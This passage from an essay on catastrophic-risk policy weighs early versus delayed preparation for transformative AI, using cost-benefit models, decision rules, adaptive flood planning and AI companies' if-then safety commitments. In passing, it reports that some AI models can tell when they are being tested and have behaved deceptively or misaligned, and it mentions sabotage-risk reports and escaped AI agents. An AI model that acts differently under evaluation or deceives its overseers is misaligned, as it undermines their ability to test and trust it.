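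Nordhaus looked for such tails in the economic records of 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls in output of more than 15%, he estimated a Pareto exponent of about 4.2, well above a risk aversion of 2. For the worst cases the exponent was only about 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, so the true value could be below 2. He also writes that with an exponent of 3, risk aversion would have to reach 4 before the theorem applied. But if the exponent describes the chance of falling below a given level, as in his estimates, risk aversion would only have to reach 3. A record of national disasters also can't include a collapse of the whole world.

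The theorem also requires the harm to become infinitely bad as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus points out that a society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in a number with a million zeros. Real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

His most useful point for planning is that Weitzman's model contains no policies. If no policy could prevent the worst asteroid impacts, those impacts would not affect which policy is best, however bad they were. In the break-even rule, the share prevented would be zero.

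Weitzman answered the first critique in March 2009 in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He says that the mathematical form matters less to him than the ideas behind it. He also notes that Nordhaus's own climate models use the kind of utility function whose extreme results Nordhaus objects to. He had already argued in the original paper that anyone can remove the infinity by imposing a limit, but that the answer then depends on the limit.

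Nordhaus is right that the theorem doesn't justify unlimited spending, but Weitzman is also right that assumptions about the worst cases can decide the answer. In Jones's table, for example, counting a single future generation nearly doubles the best level of spending.

### When tiny probabilities swamp everything

The asteroid example is one case of a wider problem, which Yudkowsky illustrated in 2007 with a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if you refuse. However unlikely you think this is, the stranger can name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always prefers a tiny chance of a large enough benefit to a smaller benefit that is certain.

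Fanaticism is hard to avoid, even though most people find it absurd. Suppose you can save a million people for certain, and you are offered a trade that multiplies the number saved by ten but lowers the chance of success by a thousandth of its value. The trade looks excellent, and so does the next one. After 20,000 such trades, the chance of saving anyone is about two in a billion. If you reject that gamble, you must refuse one of the trades that led to it, although each looked as good as the last.

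The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero. But you can divide most risks into pieces smaller than that. An American's chance of dying on the road on any given day is about 1 in 3 million. Someone who ignored each day's risk would never wear a seat belt, even though the risk over a lifetime is close to 1%.

A simpler defence is to limit the size of the loss, because tiny probabilities can dominate the calculation only if the possible loss grows without limit. If the loss can't exceed $100 trillion, removing 1% of a one-in-a-billion risk is worth at most $1,000. At a probability of 5%, the same reduction is worth up to $50 billion, enough to justify a large programme without assuming an unlimited loss.

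A critic could reply that the relevant probability is the chance that the spending makes a difference. If the risk is 5% and a programme removes 1% of that risk, the chance is 1 in 2,000. That is small, but governments routinely pay to reduce smaller risks of death. The charge of fanaticism is therefore much weaker once the risk reaches several per cent.

The charge has more force against arguments that count everyone who might ever live. Shulman and Thornley say these arguments go too far, because they would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. A government that followed them might cut pensions and medical care to pay for permanently isolated underground colonies. Voters would not accept this, so Shulman and Thornley want governments to rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, plus whatever people are willing to pay for the sake of future generations.

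### Are the probabilities too unreliable?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no suitable set of past cases for AI catastrophe, as insurers have for car crashes, and no established theory, as astronomers have for asteroid orbits. Their estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at judging events that almost never happen.

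In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley call their figures for AI the most speculative of their three risk estimates. In FRI's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The forecasters' records on short-range questions don't show which group is right.

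Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates often need only to exceed some low value. Whether they do depends on what the government plans to buy. Spread evenly over the century, the tournament's estimates come to about 0.4% a decade for the experts and 0.05% for the superforecasters. In Jones's model, with his starting values, the best level of spending is zero when the risk is below about 0.3%, so only the experts' estimate would justify any spending.

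This dispute matters less for a smaller programme. At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3,300 trillion. Even on the superforecasters' estimate, a programme that removed 1% of the risk over the next decade would be worth about $16 billion before discounting. The $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley allow for AI would therefore be worth spending if it removed that much of the risk. The same is true if the risk is 2% or 8%, so disagreement within that range doesn't affect this decision, though a disagreement between one in a thousand and one in a billion would matter a great deal.

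Choosing not to spend also relies on a judgement about the probability, since it makes sense only if the expected benefit is below the cost. But Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much stronger against policies that place heavy burdens on people who don't accept the estimate. A government that bans a technology because of a 5% risk should be able to explain where the 5% came from. It needs less certainty to pay for research or better monitoring.

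Some preparation can be justified without these estimates. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. This calculation can draw on history, because pandemics that damaging have occurred about once a century. AI catastrophes have no such record, but measures against them that also prevent ordinary cyberattacks can partly pay for themselves by avoiding the losses from those attacks.

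### Ruin and the precautionary principle

Under the strong precautionary principle, governments should restrict an activity that might cause serious harm until someone shows that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this gives no guidance, because restrictions can cause serious harm too. For example, stricter drug testing keeps dangerous medicines off the market but delays medicines that would have saved lives, so a regulator who followed the principle consistently could neither approve a new drug nor hold it back.

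In 2014, Taleb and four colleagues defended a narrower version that applies only to ruin, meaning harm that is irreversible and so widespread that nothing can recover. Ordinary losses can average out over time, but a player who dies in Russian roulette can't play the later rounds. A civilisation that accepts a 1% risk of extinction every decade has about a 10% chance of extinction over a century and a 63% chance over a thousand years. They therefore reject ordinary cost-benefit analysis for such risks. They applied their argument to genetically modified crops, which many scientists did not consider a risk of ruin.

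This version avoids much of Sunstein's objection, and he accepts a limited principle against catastrophes. But it doesn't settle what to do when both choices carry a risk of ruin. Some economists argue that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which people have dangerous technology but can't yet afford enough protection. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises work showing how faster technological development can lower the total risk by bringing safety sooner.

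The argument for getting through a dangerous period quickly depends on whether moving faster makes each year more dangerous. Suppose the period lasts 50 years with a 0.1% risk each year, for a total risk of 4.9%. Getting through it in 25 years would reduce the total to 2.5%. But if moving faster doubled the yearly risk, the total would be 4.9% again, and if it tripled the yearly risk, the total would be 7.2%. A company that skips safety tests to move faster can't assume it is reducing the total risk.

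Sunstein's objection is just as strong when disaster is more likely, because a precaution should be judged by how much it changes the total risk. A 5% chance of disaster justifies a burdensome restriction only if the restriction lowers that chance and doesn't create a comparable danger elsewhere.

### The benefits that caution gives up

Some precautions also delay benefits, and that loss should be included in their cost when applying the break-even rule. Suppose that postponing transformative AI for a year costs $1 trillion in forgone benefits. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening, the delay breaks even only if it removes the entire risk. If the chance is 5%, the delay is worthwhile if it removes more than a fifth of the risk. The objection that precautions delay benefits is therefore weaker when a catastrophe is more likely, but it still applies.

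Jones has also asked how much risk people should accept for the benefits of AI. He imagines a technology that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. Jones (2025) reports in a set of slides that people with low risk aversion (logarithmic utility) would accept a 33% chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, the acceptable chance falls to 2% or less, because extra consumption adds little to the lives of people who are already rich.

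This result changes if AI also cuts death rates in half. Even people with a risk aversion of 3 would then accept about a 25% chance of dying because of AI. Someone who cares only about their own survival has no reason to prefer dying of cancer to dying because of AI, so they would accept a higher risk from AI if it reduced their risk from disease by enough. The result covers only people alive today and assumes that AI would deliver the cures. Someone who also cares whether humanity continues would accept much less risk.

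A similar calculation applies to delaying transformative AI. The world has about 8 billion people, and about 60 million die each year. If transformative AI would quickly halve the number of deaths, a one-year delay would result in about 30 million deaths that the technology could have prevented. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. The threshold would be lower if the cures took decades to arrive, or if the calculation counted years of life, since most of the people who die each year are old.

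This objection applies mainly to delays and bans. Most of the measures that Shulman and Thornley recommend, such as safety research and pathogen monitoring, don't hold back useful technology, so their main cost is money.

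## Is it better to prepare early or to wait for clearer evidence?

A programme can pass the break-even test and still be worth postponing, because next year's evidence may show that nobody needs it, and any money already spent on it would be wasted. But people who wait may not find out that the event it prepares for is coming until they have too little time left to do much about it.

### Comparing the two costs

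Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 1,000. Preparing now costs 10 and would halve the loss. If we wait, we will learn for certain whether the event is coming and pay the same 10 only if it is, but the response will be less effective.

Doing nothing costs 50 on average. Preparing now costs 35, which is the 10 plus a 5% chance of losing 500. If the late response keeps a share k of the early one's effect, waiting costs

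0.05 × (10 + 1,000 − 500k) = 50.5 − 25k.

This is less than 35 only if k is more than 62%, which means the late response must prevent a loss of more than 310, compared with 500 for the early one.

You can reach the same figure by setting the two mistakes against each other. Acting on a false expectation wastes 10 in 95 cases out of 100, or 9.5 on average. Acting late gives up part of the benefit in the other five cases, or 25 × (1 − k) on average. The higher the probability of the event, the more effective the late response has to be:

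| Chance of the event | Share of the early effect that a late response must keep |
|---|---|
| 1% | none, because preparing early costs more than it saves |
| 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 62% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 20% | 92% |

Increasing the cost of the late response from 10 to 100 would raise the threshold at a 5% chance only from 62% to 80%, because people pay that cost only if the event is coming.

The example favours waiting because it assumes a perfect warning. Suppose people wait for a sign that appears before 80% of events but also in 10% of the cases where nothing happens. A fifth of the events then come without warning, and some money is spent on false alarms. For waiting to do as well as acting early, the late response now has to be 82% as effective as the early one.

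### Mosca's inequality

How well a late response works depends largely on how long it takes to put in place. Cryptographers have a simple rule about this, which comes from Michele Mosca of the University of Waterloo. Large quantum computers would break the public-key encryption that protects much of the world's data. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations must replace this encryption before such machines exist, and even sooner if their data has to stay secret for a long time. His inequality tells them to worry if

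x + y > z,

where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years the replacement will take, and z is the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption.

The secrecy period counts because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later. Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 25 years and needs 8 years to replace its encryption, and a quantum computer that can break the current encryption will arrive in 20 years. The secrecy period and replacement time add up to 33 years, so the hospital should have started 13 years ago. An eavesdropper who has been recording its messages will be able to read those from the past five years while they still need to be secret. A shop that also needs 8 years to replace its encryption, but has to protect card numbers for only 3, has a total of 11 years and can wait another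 9 before starting.

Nobody knows z, so we have to estimate how likely the machine is to arrive within the number of years given by the sum. At a constant hazard rate of 2% a year, the chance is 49% for the hospital and 20% for the shop. The median arrival time at that rate is 34 years, and the shop would be wrong to conclude that it was safe just because its own figure is only 11 years.

Many security problems have no such deadline, because a company can remove malware or patch a bug soon after finding it. By contrast, Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* points out that encryption is a foundation that takes many years to replace, with no quick fix if it fails before then. Whether to prepare early for another risk depends on which kind of problem it resembles.

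Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, note that major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. If a law takes five years, a government has to start at least five years before it needs the law, however weak the evidence is then. Ord estimates a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, which would give such a law, if begun today, a 1 in 5 chance of coming too late. Kokotajlo's median forecast is 2030, and on that forecast the law would probably come too late.

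AI also has something like Mosca's secrecy period. Developers can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a safeguard invented in 2030 won't protect against misuse of a model released in 2027.

### The option value of information

The economic case for waiting rests on option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until you know more. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, shows that irreversibility can favour waiting, because money spent on a policy may be impossible to recover, or acting, because damage to the environment may be impossible to undo.

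In his example, a government can pay $2 billion to stop a source of pollution that emits 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year, and 2% of the accumulated pollution disappears naturally each year. At a discount rate of 4%, the policy prevents $2.5 billion of harm. It would therefore pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, with a net gain of $500 million.

But suppose that in ten years the government will learn whether the harm is $10 or $30 a ton, which are equally likely. At $10 the policy wouldn't be worth its cost. Waiting saves $1.330 billion on average, because the government pays later and perhaps not at all, but it allows $1.243 billion of extra harm. Waiting is therefore better by $87 million, even though acting now is better than never acting.

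This result is sensitive to its assumptions. If only 1% of the pollution disappears each year, the extra harm from waiting rises to $1.492 billion, and acting now is better by $162 million. By the same calculation, acting now would also be better if the government could recover more than about 75% of its money by repealing the policy after ten years. Preparations that are easier to reverse therefore need less evidence to justify them.

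Pindyck also finds that a wider range of possible harm can favour waiting. If the harm could be either zero or $40 a ton, the average is still $20, but the advantage of waiting grows to $506 million. Waiting saves the government more if the harm turns out to be zero, and if it turns out to be $40, the government adopts the policy in year ten and the policy still works.

That last assumption doesn't hold for a sudden catastrophe, where the bad news may be the event itself. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) similarly says that in climate policy, waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action has an advantage when learning is slow and a tipping point could come quickly.

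Partial preparation is also possible. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) considers companies that can adopt AI now, wait, or pay for a small pilot project first. The pilot is worth paying for only if it improves what the company can do when it decides later.

The same applies to the example with a 5% chance of losing 1,000. If an unprepared late response keeps 40% of the early one's effect, the expected cost is 40.5 for waiting and 35 for preparing now. If spending 2 now on a trained team raised that 40% to 90%, the total expected cost would fall to 30, less than either alternative.

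### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Waiting is useful only if people learn something in the meantime. Some side effects of a technology become visible with time, while others appear only when many people use it. If regulators learn mainly from seeing the technology used, delaying its use also delays the evidence they are waiting for. This is a good argument for letting people use a technology whose harms are small or reversible.

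Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that when society can learn about the risks of a transformative technology over time, it is best to adopt it gradually. They also find that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad for society, and it can't scale back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator but doesn't bear all the harm the technology may cause. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company can scale up in each period and changes as the regulator learns more.

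A speed limit avoids a choice between a ban and no restriction. But the regulator has to be able to enforce it, and the model has only one company, so the proof doesn't cover a government that limits its own companies while foreign rivals continue. To set the limit, the regulator also needs an estimate of the probability that the technology is harmful, and that probability is disputed for transformative AI.

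### Rules that come too early

The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology is easy to change early on, when people don't know what its effects will be, and hard to change by the time they do. It is named after David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology in 1980. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the technology becomes hard to change because people and institutions adjust their behaviour to it, and groups with an interest in keeping it resist control. For example, by the time planners understood what cars did to cities, millions of people lived in places they could reach only by car.

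People can cite the first half of the dilemma as a reason to wait and the second as a reason to act, so it doesn't settle the matter. It does suggest that early measures should be easy to change.

Rules written early can become outdated. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Such a threshold made sense when developers improved models mainly by training them with more computing power. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now also improve a model's performance by letting it use more computing power when it answers. A model could become more dangerous without crossing the threshold. Officials may keep an outdated rule because companies have already paid to comply with it.

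This is a stronger argument against detailed rules than against preparation in general. The EU's law lets the European Commission change the threshold without a new law, which reduces the harm from choosing the wrong number. Training inspectors or paying for research also commits a government to much less than telling every company how to build its models.

### Credibility after a named year

A failed warning can make people less willing to listen to the next one. Ord writes in his essay for Forethought that when forecasters name a year, most people treat that year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He worries that if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2035, people who warned about it will have lost much of their influence, perhaps shortly before it does arrive.

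The calculation can also include the damage a false alarm does to people's trust. Before counting that damage, preparing early was better by 5.5 when a late response kept 40% of the effect. Waiting would be better if a false alarm did damage worth more than about 5.8.

But the loss of trust comes mainly from a confident prediction, and a government can prepare without making one. A town can build a flood wall without predicting the year of the flood. Ord suggests telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This is harder to turn into a headline than "AGI by 2027", but it wouldn't be proved wrong if AGI hadn't arrived by 2028.

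### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks comes slowly. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work or even do harm. If they wait for conclusive evidence, society may be unprotected when the harm comes. Bengio and colleagues take no position on which policies governments should choose.

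Time alone may not produce clearer evidence. Tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and some models can tell when they are being tested. Developers also don't publish everything they know about their training data and internal safety problems. A government that simply waits could still lack this information in five years.

The evidence can also be out of date by the time it is published. The report appeared in February 2026 but covers research published before December 2025. It says that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By April, METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate had reached three hours.

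Some early measures help solve this problem by producing evidence. If companies must report incidents and let outsiders test their models, a government will know more when it decides on costlier measures. The case for delaying these early measures is therefore weak, unless they are expensive or expose information that helps attackers.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, but it rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the possible harm is severe. It decides case by case, addressing some risks now and deferring others until researchers know more about the relevant abilities.

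Deferring a risk is reasonable only if it won't suddenly become urgent. The paper predicts no large jumps in AI's abilities as long as the inputs to development grow steadily, though it says progress may speed up. Even without a jump, a risk could become urgent before developers finish a safeguard that takes a long time to build. They could therefore defer only the risks they can respond to quickly, and would have to start early on the rest.

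### Will the uncertainty clear in time?

Ord expects the uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive to last until it is almost here, when only crude, hurried responses will be possible. He compares officials who pick whichever date suits them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as if it won't erupt, because the experts also think that outcome is credible.

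Events since 2023 partly support him. Researchers have learned a great deal about what AI can do, and Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts have moved closer together, but according to Ord their medians are still 15 years apart.

Still, uncertainty can shrink enough to affect a decision before it disappears. A government can see that AI agents have become good at hacking, and protect hospitals and power companies, without knowing what year transformative AI will arrive. Ord's argument applies best to measures that depend on knowing that date, and less to those that respond to abilities people can already observe.

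### Dividing effort between early and late arrival

People who decide to prepare still have to choose which dates to prepare for. Ord advises governments, academics and civil society to hedge against early arrival by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. But he suspects that AI safety specialists may already be betting on early dates rather than just hedging against them.

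He argues for keeping some effort for later dates because the world could change so much. By 2035 different companies might lead the field, and American export controls might have helped China build a stronger chip industry. The public might also support rules that are impossible now. Plans that depend on today's politicians and companies would then be of little use.

Later arrival also leaves time for projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. Ord thinks a book needs about five years to have real influence. With a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives before then, the book keeps about 80% of its value. He guesses that if someone's best project takes five to ten years, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for the chance of early arrival.

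Ord supports this with examples from his own life. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. He also nearly didn't write his book *The Precipice* because he feared AGI was too close, but he is now glad he wrote it. He chose these successes in hindsight, so they show that slow projects can work but not how often they do.

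Some readers of the essay accepted his wide range of dates but replied that most people should still work on early arrival. One gave three main reasons:

- Work on early arrival has more influence, because fewer people are doing it, the situation is more dangerous, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one.
- The chance of early arrival is high. This reader put the chance that AI will fully automate AI research at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five.
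- Work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI arrives late, while work aimed at late dates is less useful if AI arrives early.

Much of this disagreement is about how likely early arrival is and how valuable it would be to have prepared for it. Suppose that each doubling of the effort spent on a scenario adds the same benefit if that scenario happens. If that benefit is equally valuable whether arrival is early or late, the best share of effort for early arrival equals its probability, which is 20% on Ord's figure for the next five years. If the benefit is worth three times as much in the early scenario, the share rises to 43% (0.6 / 1.4). If the chance of early arrival is also 50% rather than 20%, the share rises to 75% (1.5 / 2). The 20% and 50% refer to different milestones, so part of the gap between them may come from definitions.

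The calculation assumes that work for one scenario is useless in the other. If the reader is right that work on early arrival would also help with later arrival, that work should get an even larger share. Better security against escaped AI agents, for example, would probably help at any date, unlike a plan built around the current US president or today's leading companies.

Another reader objected that focusing on early dates can do harm if AI arrives late. AI companies have argued that safety-minded developers should lead the field because powerful AI is coming soon, and they have then pushed the field forward. This is a good objection to using early dates as a reason to build AI faster, but a weak one against improving security or training inspectors.

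The shares also apply to a whole community rather than to each person in it. A student who needs six years to become useful might reasonably prepare for later dates, while an experienced security engineer could do more by preparing for the next two years. If everyone prepared for early arrival, hardly anyone would be preparing for the later dates that Ord still thinks are more likely.

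## How can plans be made without a date or an agreed probability?

You need probabilities for early and late arrival to divide effort between them, and Ord and his readers couldn't agree on those. A government whose advisers disagree still has to choose a plan. It can estimate the losses from each plan if the technology arrives early and if it arrives late, then use a decision rule that needs no probabilities or only rough ones.

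### Three rules and three answers

Suppose a transformative technology could arrive early, late or somewhere in the middle. A government can start an emergency programme now, build up its defences slowly, or wait. These are the total costs, including both the money spent and the damage suffered:

| Plan | Early arrival | Middle | Late arrival | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency programme | 60 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
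| Slow build-up | 90 | 30 | 20 | 90 |
| Waiting | 120 | 70 | 5 | 120 |

A government that wants to avoid the worst case picks the emergency programme, because it never costs more than 60.

Another rule minimises the largest regret, the difference between what a plan costs and what the best plan would have cost, given what happened. The best plan costs 60 if the technology arrives early, 30 in the middle case and 5 if it arrives late. Subtracting these from each column gives the regrets:

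| Plan | Early arrival | Middle | Late arrival | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency programme | 0 | 20 | 35 | 35 |
| Slow build-up | 30 | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Waiting | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 |

This rule picks the slow build-up. To use expected cost instead, the government needs probabilities. If they are 2% for early arrival, 8% for the middle and 90% for late arrival, the expected costs are:

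- emergency programme: 0.02 × 60 + 0.08 × 50 + 0.90 × 40 = 41.2
- slow build-up: 0.02 × 90 + 0.08 × 30 + 0.90 × 20 = 22.2
- waiting: 0.02 × 120 + 0.08 × 70 + 0.90 × 5 = 12.5

Waiting is now the best plan. Each rule has a weakness. The worst-case rule would pick the emergency programme even if the chance of early arrival were one in a million. The regret rule can change its answer when someone proposes a plan that nobody would choose. Suppose a ban would cost 40 if the technology arrived early and 90 otherwise. The ban's largest regret is 85, so the rule rejects it, but the ban lowers the best cost for early arrival to 40. That raises the build-up's largest regret to 50, so the rule switches to the emergency programme. Expected cost avoids both problems but is only as reliable as the probabilities used.

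The probabilities don't have to be exact, though. With these costs, the emergency programme is cheapest on average only if the chance of early arrival is above 40%. Waiting is always cheapest if the chance of late arrival is above about 73%, and never cheapest if it is below 67%. Advisers who all put early arrival below 40% and late arrival below 67% can therefore agree on the slow build-up, even if they disagree about the exact probabilities.

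### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have turned this kind of test into a procedure for cases of deep uncertainty, called robust decision making. Analysts usually predict the future first and then look for the best response to it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails:

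1. The people responsible for the decision set out their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the plan's failures from its successes.
4. Everyone compares changes that might prevent the failures, and tests the revised plan in the same way.

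RAND did this for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in southern California. The agency's 2005 plan would have increased groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%, but did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases with different assumptions about the climate, the economy and the agency's ability to carry out its plan. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above its best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases.

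High costs came from a combination of three conditions: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least a 3% drop in the amount soaking into the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than expected. RAND then tested a version that kept the same first steps but had the agency compare supply and demand every five years and take further action if the gap passed a set size. This change alone reduced the failures to about 30. The agency adopted it, along with early investment in recycling and in storing water from wet years, which reduced the number to 25.

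These results come from a model, and 25 failures in 200 cases don't mean a 12.5% chance of failure, because the method doesn't require the cases to be equally likely. The calculation also assumes that the agency would respond in time when the gap grew. Still, Lempert and colleagues report that the plan won support even from people who doubted climate change. One likely reason is that much of the extra spending would happen only if shortages began.

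The method can also expose an assumption that decides the answer. In 2007 Congress was considering whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, which it later did. Two government bodies had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied that compensation from zero to 100% of the losses and found that the guarantee would save money over a very wide range of assumptions.

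The main obstacle to using this method for AI is that nobody has a model that can calculate how a safety measure affects the chance of a catastrophe, the way RAND's water model could calculate how a drop in rainfall would affect shortages. Running a model thousands of times also doesn't help with an event its builders never imagined. The method is better suited to narrower questions, such as which kinds of cyberattack a hospital's backup systems could withstand.

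### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

The water plan's five-yearly check is a trigger, an observation chosen in advance that sets off an agreed action. Planners can link several triggers into adaptive pathways, which are alternative sequences of measures with rules for switching between them. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) describes London's flood plan, first published in 2012, as a frontrunner of this approach.

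The plan covers 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion. Much of their protection depends on the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that closes against dangerous tides. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, officials review changes in the estuary every five years and update the plan every ten. The plan also sets thresholds, which London Climate Change Partnership (2021) lists. One is an average of 50 barrier closures a year. Another is a greater than 0.1% chance, in any year, of water at the barrier rising more than 6.5 metres above the national reference level. Builders have to finish the next improvements before the estuary reaches these thresholds, so the decision to build must come even earlier.

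By the first full review, sea levels had risen about as fast as the planners expected. London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) therefore keeps 2070 as the date for replacing the barrier. But the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* moves the deadline for choosing the replacement from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval. That allows 30 years instead of 20 between the decision and a working barrier. The review also found that the costs and benefits of the options had moved closer together, so it kept all of them open instead of only the two early favourites.

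The plan's hardest test is decades away, and nobody knows whether a future government will pay for the barrier on time. But the plan shows how a trigger can work without an agreed forecast. People who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can accept the same threshold, because it determines when to act whatever the speed.

Triggers are harder to use for AI because progress is so much faster. Suppose a safeguard has to be ready when AI's time horizon reaches a working month, or 167 hours. Work on it would have to start when the horizon reached:

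| Time needed to prepare the safeguard | If the horizon doubles every seven months | If it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 124 hours | 99 hours |
| 1 year | 51 hours | 21 hours |
| 5 years | 26 minutes | 18 seconds |

The working month is only an example, but the table suggests that triggers are useful mainly for measures that take months. For a law that takes five years, the trigger would have to go off when AI could do only tasks that take people seconds or minutes, and few legislators would have acted on that. Legislators would have to start work on such a law without a trigger, or pass it in advance and have it take effect once AI reaches a specified ability.

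### If-then commitments

Several AI companies have adopted triggers of their own. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a promise that if a model has a certain capability, the company will delay its release or development until certain safeguards are in place. Its main example is a model whose advice could give an attacker a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The company could then release the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The company would also have to store the model's parameters where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them.

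People don't have to agree on when such a model will exist, or whether it ever will. Someone who thinks it is decades away should expect the promise to require little more than regular testing. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI both had policies that tied capability levels to safeguards and, if necessary, a pause. Google DeepMind had a similar policy but decided case by case which safeguards each level required.

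It is hard to tell whether a model has reached the threshold. The ideal experiment would give novices a model and see whether they could build a weapon, but nobody can do this safely. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the threshold, unless the testers failed to bring out its full ability. A good result is less informative, so the Carnegie Endowment suggests requiring the safeguards once a model seems close to the threshold.

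### Promises kept, changed and dropped in 2026

Anthropic's policy provides examples of all three. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, the company promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for every later model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February (Anthropic, 2026). The company had judged that the model did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required subjective judgements. Because it had already promised the report, it didn't have to settle whether the model crossed the threshold before preparing one.

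Two weeks later Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company did not lower any existing safeguards, but it turned some future ones, including a demanding standard of security against theft, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company will follow the recommendations when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same, and it can still pause whenever it thinks it should.

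This is a real collective action problem, but every other developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will stop. According to the policy, the situation it describes had not yet arisen, so Anthropic gave up the promise before it had required such a pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports the successes Anthropic claims for its earlier policy, including stronger safeguards and similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But he also reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some no longer consider any company's safety commitments worth much.

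In May Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, saying the new version better matched the danger. Outsiders will find it hard to tell a correction from a change made for the company's convenience, because the company writes the threshold, runs the tests and can change both.

Precise numbers don't remove this problem. Under the July version of the policy, a model can cross the threshold for automated research if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. METR's November estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic doesn't show whether the pace has doubled, because its confidence interval includes values above and below a doubling.

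*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* criticises such commitments more broadly by imagining what people might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI appeared deceptive or misaligned. AI models have since behaved this way, or come close, but no such pause followed. No company had made that promise, and one that had might reasonably have changed its mind after learning how limited the behaviour was. But the example shows how people can get used to a warning sign by the time it appears. A trigger is more likely to be acted on anyway if a regulator enforces it on every developer, which would also address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone.

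### Anticipation and resilience

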